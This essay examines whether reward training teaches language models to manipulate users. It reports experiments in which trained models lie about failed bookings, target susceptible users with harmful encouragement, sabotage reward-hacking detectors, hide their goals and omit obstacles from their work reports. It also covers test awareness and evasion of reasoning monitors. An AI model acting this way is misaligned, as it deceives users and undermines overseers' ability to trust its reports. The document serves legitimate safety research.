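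By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user trials look good.

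An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. The case fits their concern, since users were rating answers about themselves and could seldom see the later results. Memory could also have given the model information about the user. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

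OpenAI removed the whole update at once when it restored the old version, so this step is not comparable to the second extinction in the case of the boy who screamed at bedtime. The sequence is strong evidence that something in the update made the model more sycophantic, but not that the thumbs-up reward did. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report removing one change at a time. It could have tested the explanation by training the same model with and without the thumbs-up reward, with no other differences.

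### A live test that changed only the reward

Meta ran almost exactly this kind of test on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. The reward therefore stood in for the long-term engagement that recommender systems are designed to increase.

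The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Messages containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

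Hearts were rare, at about one per thousand messages, so the 28% increase meant roughly 28 more per 100,000. The trained versions were more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. For example, one answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

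The goodbyes probably came from a correlation in the training data. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, perhaps because people give hearts when a pleasant conversation is ending anyway. The reward model could not distinguish those hearts from hearts earned by the goodbye itself. It was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, so it could do little to prevent pleasant falsehoods.

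The reward very likely taught the model to say goodbye more often, because the versions differed only in the weight of that reward and goodbyes became more common as the weight rose. This is much better evidence of learning than the GPT-4o case. It is also a clear example of feedback gaming, at least where the chatbot said goodbye to users who had not finished talking.

It is not clear evidence of manipulation, however. A needless goodbye is more annoying than deceptive, and Han and colleagues did not measure whether the more cheerful versions misled anyone. To show that a system had learned to manipulate, researchers would need to measure covert influence directly and find that it increased when rewarded. Experiments that train language models on simulated users' feedback attempt to do this.

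## Testing whether a language model learns manipulation from feedback

Williams and colleagues trained language models using approval from simulated users as the reward. Some of these users approved when the model lied to them or encouraged their harmful habits. It would be unethical for a company to run this experiment on its customers.

### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the answers from 1 to 10. Real people rate only a few conversations, so the researchers kept only the highest-rated sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They then trained the model to make the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely. They repeated this with each new version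 until the ratings stopped rising.

The experiment had four settings, with 28 sub-environments (such as gambling or flight booking) and about 128,000 starting prompts.

| Setting | Sub-environments | Starting prompts | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | Support for a harmful wish, such as to start gambling again | Encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
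| Booking | 4 | 12,800 | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Advice on a risky action | 8 | 25,600 | Getting the user to take the action, which the simulated user then enjoyed | Leave out the drawbacks, so that users took the action more often |
| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

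Before training, the model gave almost no harmful answers, apart from some bad advice on risky actions. It did already often agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training, it behaved harmfully, and it became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked for reassurance about selling medication from her pharmacy. The trained model called her plan clever and described the theft as borrowing.

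This is surprising because the training method only strengthens answers the model already gives, and safety training had made harmful answers rare. Williams and colleagues suggest that the method is good at picking up small differences between harmless answers. An answer that warned against gambling slightly less firmly might have earned a slightly better rating, and the next round of training would have started from there. Skinner trained his pigeon to knock a ball by rewarding similarly small changes.

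The booking assistant's behaviour most resembles the child's fake stomach ache. As in Carroll's restaurant example, users could not see that the booking had failed, and the model learned to tell them it had succeeded. At other times the model asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which could lead them to drop the request without learning of the failure. Both tactics are covert and help the model earn reward, so they count as manipulation. Agreement with a user's politics is harder to classify, because the user can see the agreement and may want it.

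In the advice setting, the simulation's design produced part of the result. Simulated users who took up the risky habit enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. The setting still shows that a model can learn to change what users do when its later ratings depend on their behaviour.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes). Harmful behaviour increased in these too, including the largest, so the result is not limited to one model. But all of them are far smaller than the systems companies now sell, and larger models might be less affected by such training or exploit it more effectively.

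An earlier worry was that systems trained on long-term results would learn to influence people more slowly and less visibly. The researchers rewarded the model over conversations of up to ten steps, but harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result offers little reassurance about better training methods.

### Singling out susceptible users

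Most people who ask a therapy chatbot for help would probably not approve of it recommending drugs. The researchers therefore split the simulated users in the therapy setting into one group that rewarded harmful encouragement and another that rewarded good advice. Notes about each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store, described users in the first group as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and those in the second as independent.

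Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the susceptible group shrank.

An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose honest answers earn a reward of 0.6 from everyone, while manipulative answers earn 0.9 from the susceptible 2% and 0.1 from the rest.

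| Policy | Reward from the susceptible 2% | Reward from the other 98% | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Manipulates only the susceptible | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.606 |

Manipulating every user gets far less reward than honesty, so a model that could not tell users apart would learn to be honest. If it can tell them apart, it gets the most reward by manipulating only the users who reward manipulation. This raises the average rating by only 0.006 over honesty, which a developer watching that average would probably never notice.

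Training can nevertheless produce strong targeting, because the model's answers to susceptible users can change separately from its answers to others. The idealised formula for reward training applies to each prompt separately and does not include the proportion of susceptible users. Suppose the model initially manipulates in 1% of its answers to all users, and β, the strength of training, is 20. With susceptible users, manipulation earns 0.3 more reward than honesty, so its odds grow by a factor of e⁶, or about 403, and manipulative answers rise to 80%. With everyone else, manipulation earns 0.5 less than honesty and practically disappears. If 2% of users are susceptible, manipulative answers across all users increase only from 1% to 1.6%.

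Training data is limited, so a model might see too few susceptible users to learn from them. But the way developers select examples can give those users more influence. In the invented example, 32 of 1,600 conversations would be with susceptible users. Suppose the developer trains on the 100 highest-rated conversations. Once the model manipulates all 32 susceptible users, their high ratings place all their conversations in that set, so 2% of users supply 32% of the training examples.

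Targeting also depends on how reliably the model can identify susceptible users. With the same rewards, manipulating a user pays only if the probability *q* that they are susceptible satisfies

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) > 0.6

which means that q must be above 62.5%. When susceptible users are only 2% of the total, the model needs a strong clue to become that confident.

In further experiments, Williams and colleagues made half the users susceptible and varied the clues that distinguished them. Without the memory notes, the model could still identify susceptible users from how they described their problem. When the researchers made these descriptions ambiguous, the model had difficulty identifying susceptible users from one message but no difficulty after two. In the hardest version, both groups started with identical messages, so the model could only distinguish them by continuing the conversation.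 It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

With the invented rewards, a model with that error rate would still average more than an honest one if half of users were susceptible, at 0.66 against 0.60. If only 2% were susceptible, it would average 0.51, because it would antagonise so many of the others. The finding about 2% therefore applies to a model with informative notes about its users, and without such notes targeting might earn less reward than honesty.

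Another version of the experiment provides the best evidence that reward caused the targeting. The notes differed only in whether the user's favourite colour was red or blue, and only users who liked red rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to target those users with it, and did so faster than when the notes called some users gullible.

A model might treat gullible people differently because it has read many stories in which swindlers do so, but it is very unlikely to have read that people who love red want encouragement to gamble. The colour mattered because of the rewards that went with it, much as Mia's screaming depended on whether it got her breaks. A second run with the colours swapped would rule out almost any other explanation.

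The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" slowed learning because it made the safety-trained model more careful at first. If so, a label that looks harmless could be more dangerous than one that openly describes a weakness. An assessor who removed words such as "lonely" or "trusting" from user profiles might still leave dozens of details that predict approval just as well, such as the time of day someone writes.

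### Why standard tests found little

After training, Williams and colleagues gave their models three public tests. The first measured whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests an answer. The second measured whether a model gives more favourable feedback on an argument, poem or solution when the user says they like it or wrote it. The third measured how often a model's completions of unfinished sentences were toxic.

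The harmful models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were susceptible, there was no difference in scores. Some models that had received additional safety training during the experiment scored better than before, although they still encouraged susceptible users' harmful wishes.

The models behaved harmfully in sub-environments they had not trained on, and a model trained to give bad advice also consistently told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The poor results therefore can't be explained simply by the harmful behaviour being confined to familiar situations. They may have arisen because quiz questions contain no user in a crisis and no hidden error.

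A better test is to give the model the same message with different user profiles and compare the answers. In one of the researchers' comparisons, a restaurant owner asked whether to take methamphetamine to get through a week of work. The model told him to take some when his profile described him as overdependent on the chatbot, but urged him to find other ways to cope when the profile described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family.

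Such a comparison requires the assessor to guess which details matter, and few would guess a favourite colour. Developers have an advantage because they can search the conversations used in training, whereas outside assessors usually have neither those conversations nor the users' profiles. The researchers found that another language model could recognise the harmful answers in therapy and political conversations, but it often missed subtler steering, such as talking a user out of a booking.

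Averages would also hide the problem in ordinary monitoring. If 2% of users are susceptible and a model manipulates 80% of them, a random sample of 500 conversations would contain about eight manipulative ones. Reviewers could easily dismiss those as isolated mistakes unless they noticed what the eight users had in common.

### The models' explanations of their own behaviour

To find out how the models reasoned, the researchers asked one of them to write down its thoughts before answering. The instructions pushed it to give a goal, the reason for that goal, and the reason for that reason. The model had never had to write down its thoughts during training.

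With susceptible users, the model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to their well-being. It reasoned that the restaurant owner needed to keep his job and that the drug was the only way to do so. It also wrote that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". But when the researchers asked the model whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, it answered no.

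The model sometimes misread the facts of a case to justify the rewarded answer. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. The model rarely gave an openly harmful motive. When confronted about treating users differently, it tended to either refuse to continue or say that it had tailored its answers.

A model that writes about telling a user what he wants to hear, so that he will return, seems to satisfy at least part of Ashton's test for intent. Such explanations may still not supply the missing evidence of foresight, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer, and the elaborate instructions practically required the model to give a motive. Writing the reasoning could also change the behaviour. When the booking assistant had to write its thoughts first, it stopped inventing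 bookings, though it still did not mention the error.

The reasoning is more useful as a warning that monitoring can miss manipulation. A reviewer who saw only concern for the user's job might approve the answer, just as someone told by a parent that a sweet was "for being brave" might not realise how loudly the child had been screaming. Establishing what the reward taught the model requires comparing its behaviour towards different users.

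### Simulated users and real people

The obvious objection to the experiment is that language models played the users. Researchers wrote the instructions that made some of these simulated users reward harmful encouragement, so it may be unsurprising that a model trained on the users' ratings learned to give it. Real people might instead be offended by a chatbot that recommended theft.

Williams and colleagues reply that the result may hold even if only 2% of people behave like their simulated users. They also point out that some well-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms that are among the few publicly known to train on user feedback or engagement. This suggests that such training may contribute, but these platforms often offer companionship and may attract vulnerable people whatever reward they use.

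*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence from tests with real people. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or its solutions to programming problems. They judged the model's output from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

After this training, the model was better at convincing the participants but no better at the tasks. The proportion of wrong answers that participants accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems. Among other things, the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs whose errors were harder to find.

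This experiment is an important complement to the simulated one because nobody instructed the model to mislead people. It was trained to win approval, and as a result it fooled real people more often. Williams and colleagues consider the experiment a conservative test of their concern, because a model can rarely tailor its tactics to a paid rater. However, a persuasive wrong answer about a text is much less harmful than encouragement to take drugs, and a model that can produce the first would not necessarily learn the second through training.

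A newer study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), tested whether real people reward flattery in personal matters. Its two experiments had 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated these answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

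In these experiments, real people gave better ratings to answers that left them less inclined to make peace, a preference the simulation had to assume. The experiments did not train a model on those ratings, but together with Meta's live test, they make the simulated result considerably more believable. Nobody has published an experiment in which a chatbot trains on real users' approval while researchers measure manipulation, and the likely harm to participants is a good reason not to run one.

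### Training for sales, votes and engagement

A chatbot trained on user ratings is rewarded for pleasing the person it is talking to, but companies can also reward a model for selling something. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small language models to compete for simulated audiences in three markets. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign speeches, and social media posts about news stories. Audience members chose between competing texts, and the models trained on the winning texts.

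The researchers told the models to keep to the facts they received. They then checked how often the texts departed from those facts or promoted harmful behaviour.

| Market | Gain from training | Change in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

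The 188.6% figure must be a relative increase, so the starting rate could have been very low. The gains in sales and votes were also modest. But the growth in misconduct is troubling because the instructions prohibited it and nobody designed the audience to prefer lies. In the therapy setting, by contrast, the researchers had told the susceptible users what to approve of.

It is less clear that the audiences rewarded the falsehoods themselves. Winning pitches may be more vivid and specific, and a model that learns to add specific details will invent some of them. Reward would then have increased deception as a side effect, like the needless goodbyes that came with Meta's heart reward. A customer who buys a jacket because of an invented feature is misled either way. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the audience pairs of equally vivid pitches, one accurate and one not,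 and measuring which wins.

### When learned cheating spreads

Rewarding some behaviours can also produce misconduct that was never itself rewarded, so there may be no specific reward that explains a manipulative behaviour.

The best-known experiments involve reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. For example, a programming model might make a test program report success without solving the problem. This is not manipulation in itself, because it does not deceive a person.

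In 2024 Denison and colleagues trained models on a sequence of increasingly serious ways to game their reward, beginning with flattery. A few of the resulting models then altered their own reward. Williams and colleagues note that this earlier study used a carefully constructed curriculum and found such tampering only very rarely.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found much broader effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to programming scores.

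The model cooperated with people who described malicious aims, and reasoned about hiding its goals while appearing well behaved. When asked to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. It had not been rewarded for any of this. Further training on ordinary chat made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it took actions by itself.

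One explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be dishonest in other ways, so learning to cheat led it to misbehave in other ways too. When the instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the misconduct spread much less, which supports this explanation. A simple learner like the one in the shop could not generalise in this way, because reward changes only its probability of screaming.

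Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) obtained a related result without reinforcement learning in *School of Reward Hacks*. They trained models to imitate about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as filling an essay with keywords because the grader counts them. The models then cheated in new situations and preferred graders who knew less. One of them, GPT-4.1, also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as encouraging harm to others or trying to avoid being shut down.

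The models' preference for ignorant graders is the finding closest to manipulation, because an ignorant grader is easier to mislead. But these models learned to cheat by copying examples. The experiment therefore shows how a tactic can spread after a model has acquired it, but does not test whether reward would have taught the model that tactic.

These results complicate the comparison with functional analysis. If a model sabotages a program, its developers could look for rewards for sabotage and find none, because the model learned to sabotage when it was rewarded for cheating. To confirm this, they would have to remove the reward for cheating, retrain the model and see whether the sabotage disappeared too.

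However, harmful behaviour learned on one task does not always spread to others. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, it transferred between some settings but hardly changed results on the standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. How far it spreads probably depends on what else the model has learned and on how the training presents the behaviour. Assessors should therefore test for spread rather than assume that a model that cheats on one task will cheat on all of them.

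### Testing finished models for manipulation

Most tests assess a finished model, and the assessor may know little about how it was trained. Some older tests examine single answers. MASK, for example, puts a model under pressure and checks whether its statements contradict the answers it gives without that pressure. Newer tests use whole conversations because manipulation often takes several steps.

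*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 scenarios in which a language model assists a simulated user. The scenarios cover emotional support, decisions close to the limits of a rule, political issues, shopping and life planning. A hidden instruction gives the assistant its main objective. The two talk for four turns, and an AI judge scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, including false urgency, emotional blackmail and invented facts. The highest possible total is 150.

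Four of the 13 models averaged more than 30 points: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. They were also among the five highest-scoring models on a public ranking of general ability. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had a lower manipulation score, so more capable models are not always more manipulative.

The most common tactics included flattering feedback and apparently deliberate underperformance. No model flatly denied a fact or persisted in a falsehood in any of the 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues think that safety training penalises such open dishonesty but leaves subtler tactics in place, such as vagueness or changing how users see their own situation. This would be an example of punishment making behaviour less visible. But their tests did not compare models before and after safety training, so the explanation is a guess.

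The simulated users gave up their independent judgement more often in conversations with higher manipulation scores. The correlation between the total score and a measure of the user's resistance was −0.89. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence were most closely linked to low resistance. Invented facts and false authority were rarer, but resistance fell more steeply with each additional point on their scores. This suggests that frequency is a poor basis for deciding which tactics to worry about.

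Versions of GPT-4o played the user and acted as the judge, so the correlation may not apply to people. It was also calculated from averages for 65 combinations of model and scenario type, and averages usually correlate more strongly than individual conversations. To check the judge's scores, the researchers had people score 1,680 conversations, two people for each. These human scores can help show whether the assistant used a tactic, but not whether a real user would have fallen for it.

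The hidden instruction is a bigger obstacle to tracing the behaviour to reward. A model that pushes an expensive product when its instructions call for sales may simply be obeying them. DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics changed considerably when the researchers gave it more harmful or more benign instructions. A high score therefore shows that a model can and will use a tactic in that situation, but not whether it learned the tactic from raters, copied it from novels or worked it out from the instruction.

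### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers also run their own tests and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. Many of these tests check whether a model is honest about its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on deceptive interactions with users, which includes tests of deception in programming and of how the model behaves when its search tool is broken. A broken tool creates a temptation like the one in the booking setting, because the model can pretend that the tool worked instead of admitting the failure.

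On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of keeping to its authorised task and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

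OpenAI's tests worked better here than they had with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had also already reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond its task more often than GPT-5.5, although still rarely.

The decision is good evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra had a serious fault, but not that reward caused it. The model could have learned to hide unauthorised actions because reports that looked clean earned higher scores. It could also have become more persistent in general, so that it took more actions and had more to leave out of its reports. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right without a comparison between versions trained on different rewards.

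OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card describes both as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives the example of a missing file. The company found that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

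Failing to mention a missing file can have the same effect as the booking assistant's failure to report an error. The user believes the work is complete and may approve it. Feedback gaming is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but the omission might equally come from a habit of writing short, confident summaries. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the user can see every error. The omissions should then become rarer if they served to hide failures, but persist if they came from habit.

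All such results are harder to interpret because the models can recognise tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that an unchanged score is bad news, because newer models are better at looking good in tests. This is plausible, but awareness of a test does not always improve behaviour, so researchers have to measure how much it affects the results.

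Tests can understate how often a model omits obstacles if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it omits them in 10% of real tasks, but in only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, about a third of the true rate. The model would be using the signs of a test as the therapy model used a user's favourite colour, to predict which behaviour will be rewarded.

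In an update to its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. In the same update, OpenAI discusses "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning is a useful warning sign because it mentions the reward directly, but a model can adapt to its graders without writing about them.

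### Which experiments can identify reward as the cause

The designs differ in what they change, and that determines how much they reveal about reward.

| Design | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Train one model with rewards that depend on an arbitrary feature of the user | Favourite colour in the therapy setting | Reward determines whom the model manipulates |
| Train copies of a model that differ only in one reward | Meta's test with hearts | That reward caused the difference in behaviour |
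| Compare a model before and after training for approval or sales | Wen and colleagues; El and Zou | The training caused the change, and its reward is the likely reason |
| Reward one kind of misconduct and test for others | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Reward training can cause behaviour that was never rewarded |
| Test a finished model | Yue and colleagues | The behaviour is present in the test situation |
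| Compare successive releases | GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor | The behaviour became more or less common, for unknown reasons |

Comparing a model before and after training leaves some doubt about whether the feedback taught it to manipulate, because training on any examples can change a model, for instance by weakening its earlier safety training. A useful control is to train another copy on the same conversations with the ratings shuffled among them. That copy receives the same amount of training and the same number of thumbs-up, but its ratings no longer depend on what it did. If only the copy with the real ratings becomes manipulative, the link between behaviour and ratings is responsible.

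This is like giving Mia her breaks on a timer, but easier because a developer can start with two identical copies of the model and train each under a different condition. Mia's analyst has to test the conditions one after another and allow for what she learned in the previous one. Training a second copy of a large commercial model may be expensive, though, and only the company has the training data, so outside assessors will often be able to show only that the behaviour exists, not that feedback caused it.

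## Changing AI training so that manipulation does not pay

A parent who discovers what is rewarding a child's tantrums can stop providing it. An AI developer can change the reward too, as well as the training examples, how far into the future rewards count, and the instructions the model sees during training. Researchers have tested each of these changes. Several reduce manipulation or related misconduct, but some only make the misconduct harder to notice.

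### Adding good examples and filtering out bad ones

The simplest remedy is to change the training examples and keep the reward the same. Williams and colleagues tried this with their simulated users, first by mixing two public collections of safety data into each round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the examples, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. Scores on public tests improved anyway, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

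A model can learn to behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another, which may be why the extra data helped so little. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

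Good examples worked better when they came afterwards. The researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misbehave generally, and then trained it on 10,000 helpful and honest conversations. Harmful answers almost disappeared from ordinary tests, but the rate was about ten times higher than in those tests, at 0.41%, when the instructions asked for answers formatted as computer code. That is still low, but Owain Evans, a co-author, points out in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that if a billion people use a chatbot every month, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misconduct affects a lot of them. These models learned by imitation, so the experiments only suggest why safety data failed to counteract a reward.

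Williams and colleagues also tried removing bad examples. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before training. The researchers compared four versions of this filter:

- a general question about whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful
- the same judgement, guided by a list of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
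- the general question again, but with vetoed conversations kept as examples of what not to do

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of it was clearly best, and combining the advantages of different versions did not reliably help. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, and the filter often missed this.

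Some invented figures show how this can happen:

| Response to a failed booking | Users approve | Passes the filter | Becomes a rewarded example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims success | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Talks the user out of booking | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Admits the failure | 20% | 100% | 20% |

Lying earns the most reward unless the filter blocks it, in which case steering the user away does. Honesty never earns the most, because the filter doesn't increase the reward for an honest answer.

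Even an accurate filter may not stop models from learning to give harmful answers. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the models still learned to give such answers from the borderline conversations that remained. In those conversations, the models were probably still rewarded for giving slightly more encouragement than before.

Developers can also correct bad examples instead of discarding them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a software-writing model that sometimes found and copied a published fix for a bug instead of working out its own. The developers had the model reflect on its faulty reasoning, revise the step and continue properly, then added the corrected versions to an earlier stage of training. They report that this improved the model's behaviour. They also screened the tasks for loopholes and audited the model throughout training,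 which suggests that they did not expect corrected examples alone to be enough.

### Correcting what the reward measures

If raters favour flattery, a developer can subtract something from the reward of flattering answers. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model agree with false claims more often than it did before. For a given prompt, the penalty is:

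λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

As before, β is the strength of training. The term m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's agreeing answers, where r is each answer's reward, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers.

In the earlier example where flattering answers had a reward of 1 and all others 0, training with β = 2 gives m₁ = e² and m₀ = 1, so the penalty is 1, which exactly cancels flattery's advantage. In the example where a tenth of the flattering answers earned +3 and the rest −1, mild training needs no penalty, but strong training (β = 2) needs a penalty of 1.85.

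With that penalty, flattery stays at 10% of answers, but the share of flattering answers that earn +3 rises from 10% to 99.7%. The penalty limits how often the model flatters, but it doesn't limit how effective the flattery is or reduce the flattery that was there from the start.

The penalty also requires a program that detects when an answer agrees with a false claim. Users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief by leaving something out. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test their minimal penalty in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the highest-scoring of several answers.

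Another approach is to give raters better information. If the person rating the booking assistant could see the error message, lying about the booking would stop earning approval. When the problem only appears later, the rater can wait before giving a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a chatbot that advised simulated shoppers. Only the chatbot could see the full list of product features. A shopper who bought something unsuitable scored −1, and one who bought nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

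When shoppers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction while their true score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. In a second version of the training, another language model simulated what happened after the purchase before shoppers gave their rating. Satisfaction and the true score then both rose. A study with human participants also found better purchases and higher satisfaction.

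The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot said, so that it gains nothing by raising false hopes. But having users judge the chatbot later helps only if they eventually recognise the harm. In the advice setting of Williams and colleagues, the simulated users enjoyed the risky habit, so waiting for the users' verdict would have rewarded the bad advice.

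A developer can reward the process as well as the outcome by having someone judge each step. This catches misconduct visible within a step, but it may miss steps that look acceptable separately but work together to mislead the rater.

### Limiting the gain from later effects

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this weakness with a model that wrote tests for a programming problem and then the solution. It earned one reward if its tests were valid and correct, and another if its solution passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests it had not seen.

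The researchers propose myopic training with approval. Ordinary training adjusts each action to increase the total of present and future rewards. Myopic training counts only the reward for the current step, so the model gains nothing now by making a later step easier. To keep the model from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds approval for actions that seem likely to be useful later.

In the earlier example of recommended videos, a myopic system would choose the ordinary video, which brings one click today, over the series that hooks the viewer, which brings 0.5. If an overseer thought a language course was worth the viewer's time, approval worth 0.6 would raise the course's total from 0.5 to 1.1. A series that was merely hard to stop watching would get no approval.

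In the programming task, the myopically trained model had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers also built a small grid world in which a program was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. A far-sighted learner learned to block the camera with one box and then earn reward for both, while the myopic learner pushed in a single box as intended. These tasks are simple, and the programming model was initially instructed to write bad solutions so that training had something to improve. They are still a fair test of the incentive, because the researchers changed how far ahead rewards counted in training but kept the reward for each step the same.

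Myopic training cannot prevent manipulation that is rewarded immediately. A single flattering answer can win approval at once, so Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not solve sycophancy. The model also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about whether a step is useful.

The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In another task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The cheating came back, because an early step could again earn reward through its later effects. They therefore warn against having raters judge by outcomes, the approach that Liang and colleagues recommend. Judging by outcomes probably does more good than harm for a single piece of shopping advice. The warning is more persuasive for an AI agent that takes many steps and can influence how its results look.

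The drawback is that a model cannot learn good plans that its overseer does not recognise as good. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues consider their method unnecessary for current systems and recommend trying better monitoring first.

### Changing what the model learns from a reward

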